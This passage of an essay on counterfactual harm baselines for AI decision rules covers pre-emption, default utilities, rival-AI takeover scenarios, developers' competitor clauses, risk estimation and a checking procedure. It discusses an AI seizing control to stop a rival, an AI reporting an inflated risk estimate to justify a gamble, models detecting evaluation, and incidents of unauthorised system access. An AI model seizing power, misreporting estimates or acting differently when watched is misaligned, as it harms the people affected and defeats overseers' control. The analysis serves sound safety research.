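Here y is the outcome that occurred, y* is an outcome the default might have led to, Y_ā is the outcome under the default, and U scores outcomes. Only cases where the default would have turned out better add to the harm, and benefits are summed separately.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but Treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it. These people make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of patients, so Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.10, while Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting λ times the harm from an agent's utility, so that the agent causes harm only when the benefit is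 greater than the harm.

This penalty can rule out the gamble even with an unedited baseline. Suppose the gamble's result is independent of what would have happened otherwise. Its expected benefit is 0.5 × (1 − 0.46) = 0.27 and its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23. The penalty outweighs the net gain of 0.04 once λ exceeds 0.04 / 0.23, or about 0.17. If the AI stops the rival and changes nothing in the other worlds, the benefit is 0.23 and the harm is zero, so the penalty has no effect on that plan.

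However, the penalty does not apply to an AI that takes control only in the 30% of worlds where the rival would have done so, because this leaves nobody worse off than in the baseline and its harm is therefore zero. Philosophers call this pre-emption. In an example that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, but if she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Let A = 1 if Alice robs him, E = 1 if Eve does, and B = 1 if Bob keeps his clubs. Then E = 1 − A, and Bob keeps his clubs only if A and E are both 0.

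| | A | E | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice abstains, and Eve reacts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice abstains, and E keeps its actual value | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Eve reacts, Bob loses his clubs whether or not Alice acts, so Alice has done no harm. If Eve's act, E, is held at its actual value of 0, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not acted, so her act has a harm of 1. Holding E fixed blocks the arrow from Alice's act to Eve's but leaves open the arrow from Alice's act to Bob.

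If the AI takes Alice's place and the rival takes Eve's, the AI's takeover counts as harmful again, as it does when the designer deletes the rival from the baseline. But deletion removes the rival whatever the AI does, while holding the rival's act fixed removes it only under plans that keep the rival inactive. So when the rival's act is held fixed, an AI that stands aside while the rival wins gets no blame for the rival's takeover.

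Blocking the arrow in every case would give an AI no credit for a rescue. The rival would be treated as inactive, so stopping it would improve nothing, and any damage along the way would count as harm. Richens and colleagues give two cases that show how hard it is to decide when to block the arrow. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Alice cannot free Bob from Eve, so she shoots him to spare him death by torture. The causal model is the same in both. They nevertheless count the theft as harm, which requires blocking the arrow, and say that the shooting is not harmful in the sense that matters, which requires leaving it open. A designer would have to decide, without help from a causal diagram, whether an AI that takes emergency powers to stop a rival is more like the thief or the shooter.

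### Defaults and what people are owed

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that a modeller who can choose which arrows to block can tailor the result. They use a default utility d instead of a default action. An event harms someone if it leaves her below d, and if it caused that outcome when some alternative would have caused a better one. Their test for causation can hold other facts at their actual values. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. If we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he would have lived without the heart attack. In the same way, a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp harms the refugees, even if rebels were about to kill them all.

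In this definition, the moral judgment depends mostly on the choice of d. If Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, Robin is worse off, but few people would call that harm. It would look more like harm if Robin had been his caddy for years and received a set every season. Similarly, a waiter who gets no tip has a stronger complaint in the United States than in much of Europe. Beckers and colleagues offer no general recipe for choosing d, and they consider it an advantage that people can debate the choice openly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also leaves the choice to the user, defining an AI's expected harm relative to a baseline decision that the user must supply.

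The choice between a default action and a default utility affects whether an AI may stand by. If the default action is to do nothing, an AI that does nothing can never cause harm, because its action and the default are identical. Under a default utility, it can. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion paper, sets the amount of harm at

max(0, min(d, u′) − u),

where u is the utility of the actual outcome and u′ that of the alternative. Take d = 0.66, and suppose the AI lets the rival win when stopping it would have led to a good outcome. The harm is min(0.66, 1) − 0 = 0.66. An AI under this rule has a strong reason to prevent disasters, and so a reason to gain the power to prevent them.

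Richens and colleagues reply that the causal test finds harm where there is none. Suppose an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter shoots the soldier because the officer did not try. A second sharpshooter would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, but never fired. If we hold that last fact fixed, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, although nothing the officer could do would have saved him. An AI that cannot stop one rival without provoking another would be in the officer's position.

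It also matters which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that injures its driver, Bob, by swerving into a fence to avoid a stationary car. The manufacturer can say the injury was justified if the car's only other option was a worse crash, but Bob says the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear. A developer who says "it was us or the rival" similarly leaves out options.

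Philosophers have tried to solve the pre-emption problem without relying on a moral default. In a standard example, a man chokes a victim whom he would otherwise have dismembered, so on the simple counterfactual account the choking is not a harm. Daniel Immerman proposed comparing the choking with doing nothing, which is the same comparison that a non-action event provides for an AI. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, argue that this fails when an agent does several things at once. If an AI cured a town's epidemic and seized its water supply, the town could be better off than if the AI had done nothing, but seizing the water would still be a harm.

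Another suggestion, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, is that Alice and Eve harm Bob together, since he would have kept his clubs if neither had been a thief. Removing two AIs from the baseline together follows the same reasoning. *Plural harm* argues that the two main versions of this idea fail, and it is at least awkward to say that Eve, who took nothing, helped to harm Bob. But counterfactual accounts are still dominant. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) discusses a new paper by Adam Wingårdh, who thinks objections from special cases have limited force.

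A baseline that changes after each choice can lead an agent in a circle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) compares three options for tuberculosis in an invented example, counting how many patients do better under each. Strong antibiotics beat leaving patients untreated for at least half of them, and weak antibiotics beat strong ones for at least half. But leaving patients untreated beats weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. A doctor who starts with no treatment and makes each winner the new standard of care would move to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse by her own test than no treatment. An AI that made each accepted plan its next baseline could do the same.

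Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, prove that such preferences are coherent if they are defined over what would have happened under every option, not only what did happen. A designer's simplest precaution is to fix one default in advance, because each plan then has a single score and the ranking cannot contain cycles.

### Whether editing defeats the purpose

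Designers use counterfactual baselines to avoid specifying what is good, but each danger they remove from the baseline requires them to specify some of it. To remove takeovers, a designer has to decide how much control an AI needs before it has taken over, and whether people who gladly let an AI decide for them have lost anything. To remove catastrophes, she has to decide how much harm counts as one. Even the case for leaving the world alone depends on a value judgement because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, impact penalties assume that people have already arranged their environment to suit themselves. That assumption is reasonable for a house or a city, but not for a future with a 40% chance of ruin.

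The reply is that a few coarse judgements are much easier to specify than a full set of values. People who disagree about most of ethics can agree that extinction and conquest by a machine are bad. The edited floors also tolerate considerable error about what would happen in the deleted worlds.

Omissions also do less harm here than in a list of goals, where nothing constrains what the AI does to whatever is missing. If a designer forgets to delete a danger from a floor, the floor drops towards the accurate forecast, which is 0.46 in the running example. Deleting too much makes the floor too strict, so the AI does less than it could. That could be disastrous if a rival is close to winning, but otherwise there is time to correct the mistake.

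This reply seems right about the edits, but a floor also needs V, the value of a world, to compare plans. The designer could also keep V coarse, for example by counting only the chance of ruin, but then the AI could not tell a lasting bad choice from a good outcome.

The objection is much stronger against a consulting AI, because removing a world also means that the people in it are not consulted. Removing worlds that a rival controls excludes nobody who could have spoken freely. But removing watched societies, or worlds that have made a lasting bad choice, means selecting people by the answers they would give. If the designer removes the 20% row, the AI can consult only people who ended up where she thinks they should, which is no better than asking her.

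## Estimating the baseline and checking the choice

Every figure in the running example is an assumption. The designer of a real AI has to estimate the chance that a rival takes control, and nobody will ever learn whether her estimate was right, because once the AI starts, the world without it never happens. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check forecasts of a 30% chance of rain by looking back at a hundred such days and counting the wet ones.

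### Why the estimate is hard

On launch day, the actual world and the baseline differ only in whether the AI is running, so the day's news is good evidence about both. Over time, the AI's work changes which products companies build, whom they hire and what their competitors try next. Most of these changes hardly affect the forecast probabilities, as with the sneeze and the hurricane, but they make the news less reliable evidence about the baseline. After five years, anyone who wants to learn about the baseline from the news has to subtract the AI's influence first.

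Small errors in the estimated annual risk also build up over the years. A 30% risk over ten years is about 3.5% a year. If the true rate is 2.5% a year, the ten-year risk is 22%, and that difference is enough to change which plans a floor allows.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has had to estimate a much smaller counterfactual. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, contains a threshold for AI that automates AI research. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe the unassisted pace any longer, because Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

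In August 2026 Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to the private data and disagreed in part. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said the models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, but that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. In November Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

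Anthropic had also changed the definition in July to cover cases where AI speeds up research while other things slow it down. If AI doubles the pace of research but everything else has halved it, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI but no faster than it was before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, since such a trend might continue without accelerating, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". These estimates covered one company over a few years, and the people making them had its internal data. A forecast of the whole world over several decades will be much less certain.

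### Evidence on the dangers

The easiest part of the baseline to measure is how soon someone else would build a similar AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that since January 2026 the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. In October the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. The measured gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on benchmarks whose data outsiders can't see. For closed models, Freedom Bunker reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

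By these figures, removing one AI would delay the next by months. But the figures all come from a world that contains the leader, and competitors owe some of their progress to the leader's work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether developers with little computing power can keep up by means such as distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two such developers, Minimax and Zhipu AI, combined. Without a leader to copy, these developers might take longer to build a comparable AI than the measured gap suggests.

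Without the leading company, its rivals might be slower but also less careful. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good safety practices spread because other companies have to match them to attract staff and customers. He accepts that the leader also speeds up the whole field. If both effects are real, it isn't obvious whether removing the leader from the baseline raises or lowers the chance of a takeover.

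Recent incidents show that developers do not fully control their systems. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes how an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* mentions three incidents, disclosed by Anthropic in July 2026, in which Claude models accessed real companies' systems without authorisation. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. These findings are good evidence that safeguards fail and that dangerous abilities spread quickly, but only weak evidence about takeover, which would require an AI to keep control against people trying to take it back.

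Estimates of the overall risk vary widely. Protos reports that Amodei put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 25% in September 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, gave 0.38%. None of these figures belongs in the first row of the running example, because they describe different outcomes and concern the actual world, where the leading developers exist, take precautions, and may themselves cause the disaster.

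### How the estimate changes the verdict

Let r again be the rival's chance of taking control, with the other rows staying in the same proportion to each other. The floor is about 0.66 × (1 − r). The gamble with a 50% chance of ruin is worth 0.50, so it passes once r exceeds about 24%.

| Rival's chance | Floor | Gamble worth 0.50 | Value of stopping the rival and leaving people to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
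| 3% | 0.64 | Fails | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.59 | Fails | 0.67 |
| 20% | 0.53 | Fails | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.46 | Passes | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.33 | Passes | 0.71 |

Two careful forecasters could easily differ over whether the chance is 20% or 30%, and that difference determines whether the floor forbids a plan that destroys everything half the time. The plan that stops the rival passes in every row. Uncertainty about the chance could therefore keep the floor from ruling out reckless plans, but it is fairly unlikely to keep it from allowing a clean rescue.

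Averaging the forecasts does not help much, because the result can depend on whether the designer uses the mean or the median. Suppose four forecasters give 5%, 10%, 15% and 70%. Their mean is 25%, which is high enough for the gamble to pass, although three of the four would have rejected it. The gamble would fail if the designer used the median, which is 12.5%.

A more cautious rule is to require a plan to pass at the lowest credible value of r. If the credible range runs from 10% to 50%, the floor is 0.59. As the low end approaches zero, the floor approaches the edited floor with the rival removed. Under this rule, the AI may have to reject a rescue that causes damage but is still much better than doing nothing. If r is really 50%, for example, doing nothing is worth 0.33, but the AI would have to reject a plan that stops the rival and leaves a world worth 0.55.

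### Developers' policies on competitors

AI companies already make decisions against a baseline that contains rivals. People make these decisions without an AI computing a floor, but the reasoning is similar. Amodei explains Anthropic's founding by saying that the company, by building AI carefully, could make the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. His floor is the risk in a world where nobody founded Anthropic (the non-action event), and nobody can observe that world either.

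Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the main justification for dropping this promise as a collective action problem, because the level of risk depends on every leading developer. Anthropic argues that if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the new version, points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, so the change was less abrupt than it seems.

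The version in force since 8 July 2026 contains three commitments that depend on competitors. In the first two rows below, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
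| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table does not cover the situation in the running example, where a careless competitor is close behind. The first row may seldom apply because the leading developers are only months apart, and one careless developer rules out the second row. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the table, but it does not promise to.

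It does restrict arguments from marginal risk, in which a company claims that its models add relatively little to the dangers that other AI systems pose anyway. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must both approve the risk report.

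These are sensible precautions, because marginal risk can mislead even when everyone calculates it correctly. Suppose three developers together create a 10% chance of disaster, and the chance would still be 10% if only one of them carried on. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, although stopping all three would remove the whole 10%. A formal floor can address the same problem by removing AIs from the baseline together, as with A and B.

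OpenAI's competitor clause is more direct. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows the company still applying the framework on 1 September and links to the 2025 update.

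The condition on overall risk sets a minimum standard, and the condition on safeguards stops OpenAI from copying its most careless competitor, but neither prevents safeguards from gradually weakening across the industry. If one developer lowers its safeguards to just above the worst in the industry and the others respond by lowering theirs, all of them could end up close to the worst while each remained slightly better than some competitor.

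So far, both companies have sometimes been more cautious than these clauses require. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pausing internal training and holding back a model until it met the company's safety standards. A designer who assumes that every rival is reckless would be ignoring this evidence, but a delay of a few weeks is a weak guide to what these companies would do if a competitor were about to overtake them permanently.

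### Who should make the estimate

A bleak forecast gives an AI with a floor more freedom to act. If the rival's true chance of causing a disaster is 20%, the floor rules out the gamble. An AI that wants to take the gamble for some other reason only has to report 25%, and nobody can prove it wrong. Developers face a similar temptation, because the worse their competitors look, the more risk they can justify taking.

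Having someone else make the estimate is the obvious precaution, but it does not guarantee that others can check the result. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of its risk reports to have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. Yet according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its broad conclusions and state that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

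If an AI estimates the baseline, its training can give it a stake in the answer. In 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues at the research organisation LawZero proposed a way to avoid this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They distinguish a system that honestly predicts what agents will do from an agent that makes predictions to influence events. A disinterested predictor has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about.

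Their predictor assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, such as "a rival AI will take control within ten years". Training pushes these probabilities towards the Bayesian posterior, the beliefs that follow from combining prior beliefs with the evidence, by removing inconsistencies. A predictor that gives 30% to a takeover and 80% to no takeover has to change one of them, because the two must add to 100%.

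Bengio and colleagues never train the predictor on its own deployed answers, and they do not let the results of deployment influence the choice of future predictors. If developers instead rewarded a forecaster whenever its forecasts led to results they liked, and a bleak forecast once persuaded them to allow a profitable plan, training would make bleak forecasts more likely, even if nobody intended it. The predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, but training never rewards it for causing them. Any goal-directed work happens in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor as a check on it.

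Bengio and colleagues want to keep the system isolated during training so that it is very unlikely to form preferences at all, whereas earlier work on oracles tried to contain a superintelligence that already had its own goals. If this isolation works, the system would have no motive to exaggerate the rival's chances. It would also ease Byrnes's worry about danger during forecasting, but only if the separate code can direct the predictor's thinking well enough.

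The proposal does not make the baseline observable. Where evidence is thin, the posterior depends heavily on the prior, and a forecast of 20% for takeover and 80% against is as consistent as one of 30% and 70%. An honest predictor could therefore give a forecast above or below the 24% threshold. The wording of the question also matters. In the earlier war example, a designer who carelessly asks for the conditional probability should get an honest answer of 72% when she wanted 5%. The predictor also cannot determine which dangers belong in the baseline or how bad a lasting bad choice is. Unless someone prevented it, a developer could still train several predictors and use the one with the most convenient forecast.

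### A checking procedure

Since the estimate will remain uncertain, a designer should find out before the AI runs how much depends on it. She can do this in four steps.

1. Write down the use of the baseline, the non-action event, the time span and the dangers that stay in, along with an estimate for each danger.
2. Predict what the AI would do. Testing a few familiar plans is not enough, because the AI will search for others, so she should also look for the most dangerous plan that the rule allows.
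3. Change one choice, predict the AI's conduct again, and change it back before moving to the next. Do the same with each estimate, over the range in which informed people disagree.
4. Compare the results, and revise the specification if a warning sign appears.

There are four such signs:

- A plan with a high chance of ruin passes.
- The AI undoes a rescue in order to return to the baseline, as in offsetting.
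- The answers that define the AI's goal have no free human author.
- A small change in an estimate or in the wording reverses a verdict. (This is worse if a rival could cause the change on purpose.)

Someone other than the AI should make the predictions in the second step. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current systems can detect when people are evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, so a system that behaves well in a test may not behave well outside it.

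Suppose the designer in the running example starts with a floor. Her non-action event is a failed start, which she sets by hand in the causal model. She uses a time span of ten years and includes every danger. The table shows what happens to the gamble and to the plan that stops the rival and then leaves people to choose.

| What she changes | Floor | Gamble | Stop the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | Passes | Passes |
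| Event: condition on the AI being off, with the earlier war figures | 0.13 | Passes | Passes |
| Time span: one year, with undecided worlds worth 1 | 0.96 | Passes if the ruin comes later | Passes |
| Dangers: remove the rival | 0.66 | Fails | Passes |
| Dangers: remove the rival and other catastrophes | 0.77 | Fails | Fails |
| Estimate: lower the rival's chance to 20% | 0.53 | Fails | Passes |

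Changing the use gives worse results. A copying AI would help a faltering rival, and a consulting AI would find no free human author for 40% of the answers.

The original specification shows two of the warning signs: a plan with a 50% chance of ruin passes, and a modest change in one estimate reverses the verdict. One repair is to also require plans to meet the floor of 0.66. Under proportional scaling, that floor doesn't depend on the rival's chance, so the gamble always fails. But the plan that stops the rival clears the floor by only 0.03, so slightly more damage would reverse that verdict too.

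A better repair is to keep the floor of 0.46 and add the cap that forbids any plan from making ruin more likely than it is in the baseline. The gamble then passes only if the rival's chance is above about 42%, so forecasters who put it at 20% and 30% would both reject the gamble, while the tests still allow a costly rescue. However, the cap fails if the AI bases the baseline on the observation that it is off instead of on an intervention that turns it off. Conditioning on being off raises the baseline chance of ruin to about 83%, and the gamble passes both tests. The designer therefore has to write the intervention explicitly into the specification, and repeat the check if her estimate of the rival's chance approaches 42%.
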